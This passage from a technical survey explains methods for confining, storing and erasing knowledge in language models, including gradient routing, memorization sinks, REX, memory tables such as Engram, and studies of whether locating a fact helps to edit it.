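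Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM resembles LoRA, because text from the forget set passes through the whole network but changes only a small part of it. With LoRA, however, the rest of the network finishes training before the adapter exists, which is simpler and makes the separation exact for correctly labelled text. But Roland and colleagues found that performance generally fell when they added several adapters together, and they warn that adapters may be too small to learn a subject from very large amounts of text.

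Another approach assigns a complete MLP to each domain. DEMix, which Suchin Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives every layer one expert per domain and uses only the expert that matches the text. Roland and colleagues found that this works badly when one domain has much less text than the others. Without a common MLP, the expert for a small domain must learn basic language patterns from very little data. FlexOlmo, a 2025 mixture-of-experts design by Weijia Shi and colleagues, also gives each data source its own expert, but trains the experts separately and merges them afterwards. Separate training shows which expert a source has influenced, but the experts cannot learn jointly from all the sources.

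### Why unlabelled text may end up in the region

No developer can label every sentence about viruses in trillions of words of training text. Data filtering and LoRA treat an unlabelled passage on virology as general text, so the main model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing can handle such passages better because of an effect they call absorption.

Knowledge from unlabelled text is also expected to collect in the designated region, in three steps. First, labelled text produces neurons there that are useful for the whole subject. Those neurons then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which reduces the error. The smaller error produces smaller gradients, so the rest of the network learns less of the same material.

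The argument is strongest for facts that the region already contains. If R returns the right birthplace for Pierre Curie, another sentence giving that birthplace produces no error and changes nothing. A new fact about Pierre still has to be learned, and every active neuron can help to store it. For the value weights in one layer, the share that goes to the designated neurons is

Σ a² over the designated neurons ÷ Σ a² over all neurons,

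because a neuron's activity a determines both how much its value changes and how much that change affects the output. If all 2,048 neurons in a layer are equally active, the 64 reserved ones receive only 1/32 of the new fact. To receive half, they would have to be about 5.6 times as active as the others. Absorption of new facts therefore requires a region that responds much more strongly to the subject than the rest of the network does.

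DEMix has no such effect because it switches off the forget-set expert when the model reads unlabelled text, so that expert cannot reduce the error. SGTM and GRAM leave the designated weights on for such text, which is also why they need the training that stops the shared weights from depending on the designated ones.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows something like absorption at the level of concepts. In layers 6 to 18 of a 20-layer model, they let the gradient from predictions of the token "California" reach only one entry of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that entry, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the closest, although the researchers had not routed them. This is encouraging for a developer with incomplete labels, but less so for one who wants to remove California and keep Oregon, because the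 developer doesn't control which related concepts the region absorbs.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a trained bilingual model. With all the masks removed, they measured the gradient for each group of weights and divided it by the size of those weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the shared ones, and English text did the opposite. The designated weights' relative gradients were also much larger for Spanish than for English, while the shared weights' differed only slightly between the two languages.

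The result supports the idea that a specialised region attracts further learning on its subject. It does not measure how much Spanish the shared weights would learn. There are about 50 times as many shared weights as specialised ones, so a small relative change in them could still matter, and gradients of the same size can point in very different directions. Spanish is also an easy case because it has its own vocabulary, whereas virology shares much of its language with medicine. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains how GRAM handles missing labels, but they have not tested this directly.

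### A few neurons for each source

A publisher might ask a developer to remove one article, but giving each of several million articles its own module would be impractical. Ghosal and colleagues therefore designed memorization sinks, in which many texts share a pool of neurons but each text uses a different selection of them.

In the small model, 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP layer are always on, and the other 30 per cent are the sinks. Each text has an identification number, which is the starting point for a random-number generator that selects 30 per cent of the sinks, so the same text always switches on the same ones. In the larger experiments, the identification number is a hash of the text, so exact copies get the same sinks but a copy with one word changed gets different ones.

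The method does not mask any gradients. Every neuron that is on can learn from the text, so the shared neurons could memorise it as easily as the sinks do. Ghosal and colleagues expect the sinks to end up with most of it because other texts interfere with them less often:

1. When the model reads a text, the shared neurons and the text's sinks both move towards predicting it.
2. Training on other texts then partly undoes this. It affects the shared neurons every time, but affects a given sink only when another text also switches it on.
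3. When the text returns, the sinks have kept more of it, so the remaining error is smaller than it would have been without them.
4. The shared neurons therefore relearn less than they lost, and their part shrinks over many repetitions.

Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified layer. Suppose the network takes N training steps, k of them on the repeated text, and every other text resembles it to the same degree ε. For the score that each group of neurons gives to the correct next token, they derive

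shared neurons: at most γk(1 − c) − γ(N − k)εc
sinks: at least γk(1 − C) − γ(N − k)pεC.

Here γ is the learning rate, c and C are limits on the probabilities the model can assign, and p is the fraction of other texts that switch on the same sinks. The first term in each line is what the neurons learn and the second is what they forget. Lowering p reduces forgetting only in the sinks.

A simpler calculation shows how the knowledge moves. Suppose a prediction is correct when the contributions of the shared part and the sink part add up to 1, and each part supplies half of any correction. Between repetitions, the shared part loses half of what it holds and the sink part loses a tenth.

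| Time the model has read the text | Shared part | Sink part |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fourth | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| After many repetitions | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The parts settle at a ratio of 1 to 5, the inverse of their rates of forgetting. The shared part never reaches zero in this example, so we should expect some leakage. The calculation also shows why general knowledge can stay in the shared neurons. If a fact appears in many different texts, each one refreshes the shared part, while any one text's sinks are refreshed much less often.

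When Ghosal and colleagues repeated a story every 40 training steps, an ordinary model kept learning and forgetting it. A model with sinks showed smaller swings, as the argument implies. The method depends on giving each text the same sinks every time it appears. It still worked when 10 per cent of repetitions used the wrong sinks, but worked much less well at 50 per cent.

Memorization sinks are meant for deleting everything specific to individual texts, so the developer removes the whole pool after training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapt the design so that a model can lose one source and keep the rest. They call these models NULLs. A source can be a document, a publisher or a group of related texts, and its name determines which sinks it uses. Training also blocks attention between different documents in the same training passage,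 because information from one source could otherwise reach another's sinks.

They trained such a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. There are roughly 10²³² ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, so every article can have a different set. Two articles share 100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average.

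However, each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles on average. An article's facts are located only in a pattern across 100 neurons, like the 12 facts on nine neurons in the previous section, and the pattern is useful only when the model switches on those 100 neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues mainly test switching off an article's sinks and using those of the most similar article instead. That leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model and knows the article's title and the method for selecting sinks could switch them on again. They also suggest setting the weights of the article's 100 sink neurons to zero, which is permanent. But about 70 per cent of the other articles use at least one of the same neurons, and deleting 80 articles this way would remove around 63 per cent of the pool. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for a few sources but not for a steady stream of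 requests, unless the pool is much larger.

Someone or something must also select which source the model uses to answer a question. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the correct article. A chatbot would need some way to choose a likely source from the user's words, and a wrong choice could make it fail to recall a fact it had learned.

### Moving knowledge in a trained model

Gradient routing, SGTM, GRAM and both designs with sinks have to be in place during a model's initial training, but many developers start with a model that somebody else has already trained. Jin and colleagues designed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) for that situation. It works on mixture-of-experts models whose router sends each token to the K highest-scoring experts.

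The developer begins by counting how often the router selects each expert i for hazardous text and for general text:

Δᵢ = frequency on hazardous text − frequency on general text.

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, together with the router weights that select them. Choosing experts by their frequency on hazardous text alone would tend to pick ones that are used often on every kind of text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, so it gains 320 copies in total. REX also scales down the originals, because at full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens. It doesn't set them to zero because that would badly damage the model's general abilities.

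Training then continues on both kinds of text. Training on hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. Training on general text updates only the original experts and the router, and REX prevents the router from selecting the new experts for general text. All other weights, including those in the attention layers, stay frozen.

The original experts thus continue to train on everything except the hazardous subject. Jin and colleagues expect them to lose their knowledge of that subject through catastrophic forgetting, which the developer wants in this case.

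The router also has to learn to send hazardous tokens to the new experts by itself, because nobody will label the text when the model is in use. REX adds two terms to the loss for this purpose. One concerns z, the average share of the router's weighting that goes to the new experts:

on hazardous text: λ_h × max(0, τ_h − z)
on general text: λ_s × max(0, z − τ_s).

The λs set the strength of each penalty. There is no penalty if z is at least τ_h on hazardous text and at most τ_s on general text. But a low average doesn't prevent the router from choosing a new expert for some general tokens. The other term therefore compares h, the highest score of any new expert, with s, the Kth-highest score among the original ones:

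max(0, δ − (s − h)), averaged over general tokens.

If s is 2.0 and the margin δ is 0.5, the penalty disappears only when every new expert scores 1.5 or less.

In the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, this training raised the new experts' share of the router's weighting from 17–27 to 65–76 per cent for biological hazards, and from 15–22 to 35–47 per cent for cybersecurity. This shift in routing does not show that the original experts lost any knowledge, and the frozen attention layers could not have lost any because training did not change them.

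Jin and colleagues therefore add a cleanup after they delete the new experts. They apply a light version of RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to the MLPs of a few early layers. It minimises

‖φ(hazardous) − cu‖² + α‖φ(general) − φ₀(general)‖²,

where φ is the model's internal vector at a chosen layer, φ₀ is the same vector before the cleanup, u is a random direction, and c and α are fixed numbers. The first term replaces the model's normal response to hazardous text with a meaningless one, and the second preserves its response to general text. Unlike the deletion of the experts, this step changes shared weights and may only suppress what they contain. The full procedure is therefore a combination of confinement and conventional unlearning.

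The developer can put the new experts back before any further training. If the router keeps sending hazardous material to them, they will store most of what the model learns from it, and the developer can remove them again before releasing the model to the public.

### What the developer must know in advance

The methods require different information at different times.

| Method | Information about the training text | When it must begin | What the finished model needs |
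|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Some words or documents to confine | Start of training | Nothing further |
| SGTM | Some forget text and a sample of retain text | Start of training | Nothing further |
| GRAM | The subject of much of the text | Start of training | A choice of modules |
| LoRA | All the text on each restricted subject | After training without that text | A choice of adapter |
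| DEMix | The domain of each text | Start of training | The domain of the input |
| Memorization sinks | A consistent number for each repeated text | Start of training | Nothing further |
| NULLs | The source of each text | Start of training | A likely source for each question |
| REX | A collection of hazardous text and one of general text | After ordinary training | Nothing further |

SGTM and GRAM seem best suited to a few broad subjects that a developer already considers dangerous, because absorption may make up for some missing labels. NULLs suit requests about particular documents, whose sources are usually easy to record. In both cases, someone has to set the boundaries before the model learns the material. A developer who has confined virology and later has to remove one patient's medical records will have no region to delete. REX lets the developer decide later, but it needs a mixture-of-experts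 model, a suitable collection of text and a new round of training for each subject.

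## The case for building a separate memory into the network

Most methods of confining knowledge require someone to sort the training text beforehand. Another approach is to give the network a component that is good at storing facts and let ordinary training fill it. The developer designs the component but does not choose which facts it stores.

The main argument for a separate memory is that it can hold more facts with little extra computation. Every weight in an ordinary MLP layer takes part in every prediction, so doubling the room for facts roughly doubles the layer's computation. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) points out that an important part of what a model has to learn is simple associations, such as celebrities' birthdays and countries' capitals. A model can look these up in a very large table with little computation, because it reads only a few entries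 at a time. Mixtures of experts also leave most of their weights idle for any one token, but each expert they use performs a full MLP calculation.

### Searching a million slots

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced one or more of a transformer's MLP layers with a memory made of numbered slots. Each slot i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both learned in training. The layer turns the vector x at a token's position into a query, finds the 32 slots whose keys have the largest dot products with the query, and outputs

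m(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ, summed over the 32 selected slots.

The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for slots that match the query better. This resembles the description of an MLP layer as a memory with one key and value per neuron, except that only the selected slots contribute to the output. When the model learns from a token, only those slots change.

Finding the best slots can take a lot of computation. With 1,048,576 slots and 512 numbers in each key, comparing the query with every key takes about 537 million multiplications per token. Lample and colleagues avoid this by building each key from two halves. The layer stores 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves, and every combination of the two is the key of one slot. The layer then compares each half of the query with the corresponding set of stored halves.

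| Search method | Comparisons | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Every key separately | 1,048,576, with 512 numbers each | 537 million |
| Two sets of half-keys | 2,048, with 256 numbers each | 0.5 million |

A slot's score is the sum of the scores of its two halves, so the layer takes the 32 best halves from each set, adds the scores in each of the 1,024 possible pairs and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest totals. This always finds the 32 highest-scoring slots. If a slot's first half is not among the best 32, there are 32 other slots with the same second half and a better first half, so the slot cannot be in the top 32.

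Quadrupling the number of slots only doubles the number of half-keys to compare, and the model reads 32 values however many slots there are. Computation therefore grows much more slowly than storage.

In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues trained models on 28 billion words of news. Each memory had 262,144 slots, and the model ran four searches per token, reading at most 128 slots in total. A 12-layer model with one memory reached a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 16.0 for a 24-layer model without one, and a model of this design ran about twice as fast as the deeper one.

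Lower perplexity does not show that a model knows more facts. Berges and colleagues tested factual knowledge directly, using an improved version in which three layers share one pool of slots. The table below gives results for models built around the same 373-million-parameter transformer. The first two tests measure knowledge of facts, and the third measures common sense about everyday objects.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA (common sense) |
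|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.37 billion | 2.6 | 17.7 | 67.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.83 billion | 4.0 | 19.9 | 68.9 |
| With memory layers | 1.43 billion | 5.8 | 28.1 | 71.2 |

The memory helped most with facts, and it helped more than extra parameters in experts did. Factual scores kept rising as the researchers enlarged the memory. With 128 billion memory parameters, a 1.3-billion-parameter model came close to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ten times as much computation.

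Performance fell when Berges and colleagues replaced more than about three MLP layers with memory layers, even though the shared memory pool stayed the same size. Looking up stored vectors seems to be a poor substitute for some of the computation that MLP layers do.

A disadvantage of learned keys is that nobody can tell which slots a fact will occupy until the model has learned it, because the query comes from the model's internal vector and the keys change throughout training. Two subjects with similar internal vectors may also share some slots.

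### How Engram looks up a phrase

DeepSeek's memory table, Engram, uses only the input words to choose which rows to look up. Cheng and colleagues argue that transformers waste several layers on recognising familiar names. They cite an experiment that translated a model's internal vectors at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. The vector represented Wales as a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana herself only in the sixth. A table could supply that information in one step.

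Suppose a model reads "physicist Marie Curie was born in", and each word is one token. At the word "Curie", Engram works as follows:

1. It replaces each token's number with one that ignores differences such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "marie curie", and the last three, "physicist marie curie".
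3. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. The two phrases together therefore select 16 rows.
4. It fetches the rows and joins them end to end into one vector, e.
5. Two learned matrices turn e into a key, k, and a value, v.
6. It multiplies v by a gate and adds the result to the residual stream, after a small step that mixes in values from nearby positions.

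The gate is

α = σ(h·k/√d),

where h is the model's current vector at "Curie", d is the length of that vector, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model rescales h and k to a standard size first. In the main experiments d is 2,560, so the gate is very sensitive to direction. If h and k are perpendicular, α is 0.5. If their unit-length versions have a dot product of 0.1, α is about 0.99, and at −0.1 it is about 0.01. Because h already reflects earlier words, the context can suppress an entry that does not fit.

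A single gate can turn a whole entry up or down, but it cannot suppress only part of it. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the bank", where a single gate cannot keep the financial meaning and remove the riverside one. It instead builds entries from a shared set of components, each with its own gate. This should help related phrases share what they have in common, but changing a component affects every phrase that uses it.

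Hashing makes some phrases share rows even in the original design. About 99,000 merged tokens can form 9.8 billion pairs, so a table with 16 million rows has one row for about every 600 possible pairs. Most pairs never occur, but Ma, Huang and colleagues warn in *TF-Engram* (2026) that a row used by unrelated phrases can become an ambiguous mixture of them. Using eight tables reduces this problem, because two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the other seven.

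A phrase is therefore stored in a combination of rows, and it may share any of them with other phrases. If a developer erased all eight rows for "marie curie", any other pair of tokens that shared one of them would lose an eighth of its own entry. Entries overlap much less than they do in an ordinary MLP layer, and the developer can calculate which rows a phrase uses without running the model.

But each row belongs to a phrase rather than a fact. A row for "marie curie" might help the model with her birthplace, her prizes and her husband. A question about "the discoverer of polonium" uses different rows, so the model can use what it stores under her name only if the shared weights make the connection. At the end of "Marie Curie was born in", the model looks up "born in" and "was born in", so attention still has to bring the information about Curie forward from her name.

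Cheng and colleagues placed their tables in layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model. An early lookup saves later layers from reconstructing the phrase, but the gate works better after attention has gathered some context. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best in layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Dividing the same number of parameters between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

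The best position may depend on the model. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports the same loss for a table in layer 1, 2 or 25, and no consistent benefit from using two layers. The team chose layer 2 partly because the computer can fetch the table's rows while processing the first layer.

Engram can fetch rows early because the text alone determines which rows to fetch, whereas a mixture of experts cannot choose a layer's experts until it has computed that layer's input. Early fetching allows Engram's tables to stay in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on its AI chips. When Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table there, text generation slowed by less than 3 per cent.

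### How large the table should be

If the total number of parameters is fixed, a larger table means fewer experts. Cheng and colleagues tested this trade-off in mixture-of-experts models. They divided each model's parameters into those it uses for a given token and those it leaves inactive, such as unselected experts and unread table rows. They kept the size of both groups and the amount of training computation fixed, and varied the share of inactive parameters assigned to the table.

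The larger models had 9.9 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active for each token. The model with no table had 99 experts and a loss of 1.7248. Moving about a fifth of the inactive parameters to a table lowered the loss to 1.7109. In models with 5.7 billion parameters, the best share for the table was also between 20 and 25 per cent. A model with about 60 per cent in the table and fewer than half the experts did roughly as well as one with no table.

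The improvement of 0.0139 corresponds to about 1.4 per cent lower perplexity. This is small but came without any extra parameters or computation.

Both extremes do worse because the table and the experts are good at different things. Without a table, the model has to use attention and MLP layers to reconstruct common names and phrases every time they occur. With too large a table, it has too few experts for predictions that depend on more than the last few words. For example, a row selected by the last three tokens cannot contain the answer to a long arithmetic word problem. Each extra row also helps less as the table grows. When Cheng and colleagues added larger and larger tables to a fixed set of experts, the loss kept falling, but each further reduction of roughly the same size required multiplying the number of rows.

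The Qwen team repeated the fixed-budget test and also found the lowest loss with about 25 per cent of parameters in the memory table. But scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not clearly improve. In the table below, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and MMMLU has similar questions in several languages.

| Parameters in the table | Loss | MMLU | MMMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
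| 0% | 1.202 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 46.0 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 68.2 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 67.7 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 67.8 | 56.7 | 44.6 |

Cheng and colleagues got a different result. Their 27-billion-parameter model with a table beat an equally large mixture of experts on a wide range of benchmarks. The two teams used different architectures and training data, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

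The evidence is stronger when the table is added alongside the experts rather than replacing them. In the Qwen team's tests, adding a table raised the MMLU score from 62.8 to between 64.1 and 64.9, depending on the table's size. Scores on a Chinese exam benchmark rose steadily from 66.9 to 74.9 as the table grew. On MATH, the smallest table gave the largest gain, even though the loss kept falling with larger tables.

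An added table does not always help. Yang and colleagues built their own version of Engram and trained it with two ordinary transformers. It lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29 in a model with 340 million parameters, but made no real difference in one with a billion (15.60 with the table and 15.57 without). They were testing a rival design and may have put less effort into tuning Engram. Together, these results are stronger evidence that a table can add capacity with little extra computation than that it makes better use of a fixed number of parameters.

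### Two models released in 2026

Two large models with downloadable weights now use this kind of table. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026, and DeepSeek described its own model the following month in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The sizes below come from the developers' reports.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the table | 552 billion | 125 billion |
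| Parameters in the table | 196 billion | 51 billion |
| Total | 748 billion | 176 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 8 billion when reading a prompt, 16 billion when writing | 6 billion |
| Phrases it looks up | 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 2 and 3 tokens |
| Layers with a lookup | 2 and 15 | 2 |

Other figures circulate because people count different parts. SemiAnalysis notes that the widely quoted 125 billion for the Qwen model leaves out the table. Qwen's model card also lists 4 billion parameters for a module that predicts several tokens ahead, which would bring the total to 180 billion.

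Each of the two layers has eight tables for each of three phrase lengths, or 48 tables in all. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so together they hold about 197 billion numbers (48 × 16 million × 256), which accounts for DeepSeek's total. For every token, the model reads 48 of its 768 million rows. DeepSeek dropped the step that mixes values from neighbouring positions because the improvement was too small to justify the extra complexity.

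The tables make up about 27 per cent of the inactive parameters in DeepSeek's model and 30 per cent in Qwen's. Both figures are slightly above the range that Cheng and colleagues found best in much smaller models.

### Which facts end up in the table

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, measured what these two tables contribute. They set every row to zero and tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known people and works. The accuracy of DeepSeek's model fell from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent, a loss of about 70 per cent of its correct answers, though its answers were still well formed. Qwen's model lost only about a third of its correct answers.

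The answers that the model still gave after the table was zeroed must have come from the shared weights. The lost answers are harder to interpret. Some of those facts may have been stored only in the table, but co-adaptation could also have left part of a fact in the shared weights, which cannot produce the answer without the table. Zeroing the table therefore shows how much the model relies on it, but does not measure how much knowledge the shared weights contain.

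DeepSeek's table seems to matter most for rare names. Chen and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens of other text, the rows for "The" came up about half a million times, but the rows for the book's name came up at most 15 times.

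Chen and colleagues also stored the table at low precision, with about one bit per number. DeepSeek's model then named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess as the author. Its accuracy fell by 6.2 points on questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, but by only 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. In Qwen's model the pattern was less regular, although accuracy again fell least on the most popular subjects.

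The explanation may be the same as for memorization sinks. The rows for a rare name change only when the training text contains that name or another phrase with the same row numbers, so they should lose less information between appearances of the name than the shared weights do. A famous fact appears often enough for the shared weights to keep it too.

### Separate memories for rare and common knowledge

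*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from Apple, makes this division part of the design. A small "anchor" model processes every text, and a large memory bank holds extra parameters in four levels. The first level has 16 blocks, the second has 16² = 256, the third has 4,096 and the fourth has 65,536. For each text, the model fetches one block from each level. If a block at level l contains s_l parameters, then

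parameters fetched = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄
parameters in the bank = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄.

With a million parameters per block, for example, the model would fetch 4 million at a time from a bank of about 70 billion.

A block in the fourth level is active 65,536 times less often than the anchor model. It also learns from texts that are more alike, so unrelated material is less likely to overwrite its contents. The Apple researchers expect common knowledge to collect in the first level and the most specific knowledge in the fourth. Performance always improved when they enlarged the bank, which fits the idea that the extra blocks store rare facts.

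This design groups knowledge more by subject and less by wording than Engram does. That could suit a developer who wants to remove a whole topic, if the topic roughly matches one or more blocks. But the blocks reflect what the training texts have in common, so a dangerous topic could easily be split among several blocks or share one with harmless material.

### Moving facts out of the parameters

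*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts out of the network and into an ordinary database. Before training, the researchers annotated the entire training text and extracted 54.6 million facts. Each database entry has three parts, such as a person, the relation "birthplace" and the name of a city. The researchers also inserted a database query into the text wherever one of these facts appeared.

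The model learns to write database queries itself. To give Marie Curie's birthplace, it writes a query with her name and the relation, a program returns "Warsaw", and the model continues the text. The training loss excludes the values the database returns, so the model is trained to write the right query and use the result, but not to predict "Warsaw" at that point.

Keeping facts in a separate database gives much better control over an individual fact. Changing a database entry changes the answer the model receives, and deleting an entry doesn't affect the others. Facts that exist only in the database are no longer stored in the model's parameters.

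The separation is only as complete as the annotation. If the text also mentions "the Warsaw-born physicist" and the annotation misses it, the model can learn the connection from that phrase in the usual way. Many kinds of knowledge, such as a practical understanding of how to keep a cell culture alive, are also hard to express as database entries.

Ma and colleagues instead add an explicit table to a model that has already finished training. They collect phrases from a body of text, convert each into a vector with a separate encoder, and give every phrase its own entry. Since they keep the original model frozen, they can choose exactly what the table adds. Adding the table to Qwen3-0.6B raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4. But because the original parameters don't change, removing an entry cannot remove a fact the model had already learned.

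### What each design guarantees

None of these memories guarantees that a fact is stored only there. A table's rows are convenient for storing facts about particular names, but the shared weights can also learn those facts. They may have to, because a question can describe a person without using the name that selects the right rows.

| Design | What selects an entry | Where the same fact may also be |
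|---|---|---|
| Product-key memory | Learned keys | Shared weights and other slots |
| Engram | The last few tokens | Shared weights and the rows of other phrases |
| Hierarchical memories | The text being processed | The anchor model and other blocks |
| TF-Engram | An exact phrase | The frozen model |
| Limited-memory model | A query written by the model | Shared weights, if the annotation missed a mention |

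A developer who needed a guarantee could combine a table with the methods of the previous section. The developer would allow text on a dangerous subject to change only the table's rows, and would train the model to work without those rows. But this would again require labeling the text, which a built-in memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

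## Does finding where a fact is stored tell us where to change or erase it?

Most developers work with models that have neither a designated region nor a memory table. To remove a fact from such a model, they either change all its weights or try to find where the fact is stored and change only those weights. If the search methods described earlier work, changing the weights they identify should work better than changing others. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023. Which weights are changed seems to matter little for changing a model's answer, but it may matter more for erasing a fact permanently.

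### Tracing a fact, then editing it

Meng and colleagues found that causal tracing and ROME edits agreed on average, since both gave their best results in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by

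rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. Yet edits at layer 6 scored an average of 99 per cent. At that layer, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of its edit was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

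These figures make tracing look somewhat worse than it is, because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

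An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because every layer adds its output to the same running sum. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two matrices, R and S. For Pierre Curie's key, R returns Paris, (3, 1), and S returns (0, 0). An editor who wants the answer to be London, (0, 3), can make S return (−3, 2) for that key. The sum is now exactly London, so the edit has worked. But it hasn't erased the old fact, because R still returns Paris, and anyone who resets S will get that answer back.

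Hase and colleagues think causal tracing does show where a model's activity carries information about a fact, but that where an engineer should intervene is a separate question. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, which is where ROME works best on average.

### Neurons for "these" and "those"

The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT seemed to locate a fact much more precisely than a range of layers could. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search for the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The singular neuron appeared for 93 per cent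 of combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that".

Setting the plural neuron to zero made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely too. It had the same effect on "scattered", which more often describes plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off these neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

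ROME changed the answer in over 96 per cent of their tests. But the edits often failed when the fact was asked about in reverse, as Meng and colleagues had also found, and often failed when a word was replaced with a synonym. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer about a toothache but a dentist about "tooth pain".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of words rather than knowledge. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as knowledge. The dentist example matters more to an engineer because it shows that an edit can change a fact under one wording and leave it intact under another. This could happen because knowledge is spread out, or because the model stored the fact in two separate places and the editor found only one.

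### Hiding a sentence and looking for it

If edits can succeed in the wrong place, a successful edit is poor evidence that a search method has found where a fact is stored. Agreement with another search method is also poor evidence, because both might favour neurons that are very active whatever the subject. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call such a comparison circular, since it measures only whether the methods agree. They instead choose where the fact will be stored before the model learns it.

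Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, had already done this on a small scale. They collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, too late to be in their models' training data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly chose 0.1 per cent of the value vectors in its MLP layers, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five search methods to try to identify the neurons with those vectors.

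The best method, Hard Concrete, switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recall the sentence, then selects the neurons that had to stay on. Limited to as many neurons as had been trained, it found 46 to 56 per cent of them in the four models tested. The method of Dai and colleagues found 14 to 54 per cent, while random guessing would find 0.1 per cent. Existing methods can therefore locate planted text much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

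Chang and colleagues also tried to delete passages that models had memorised during ordinary training. The table shows the results of switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy is the share of a passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| How the neurons were chosen | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
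|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming, a similar method | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Highest activity | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods that erased most of the target also did the most damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, much of this damage was to related passages. Switching off the neurons for one postal address harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and switching off those for a quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible harmed its memory of other such quotations. The search for neurons may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no search could separate them. Switching off the same number of neurons in a single layer usually erased much less, which suggests that the passages were spread over many layers.

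### Unlearning in the right and the wrong place

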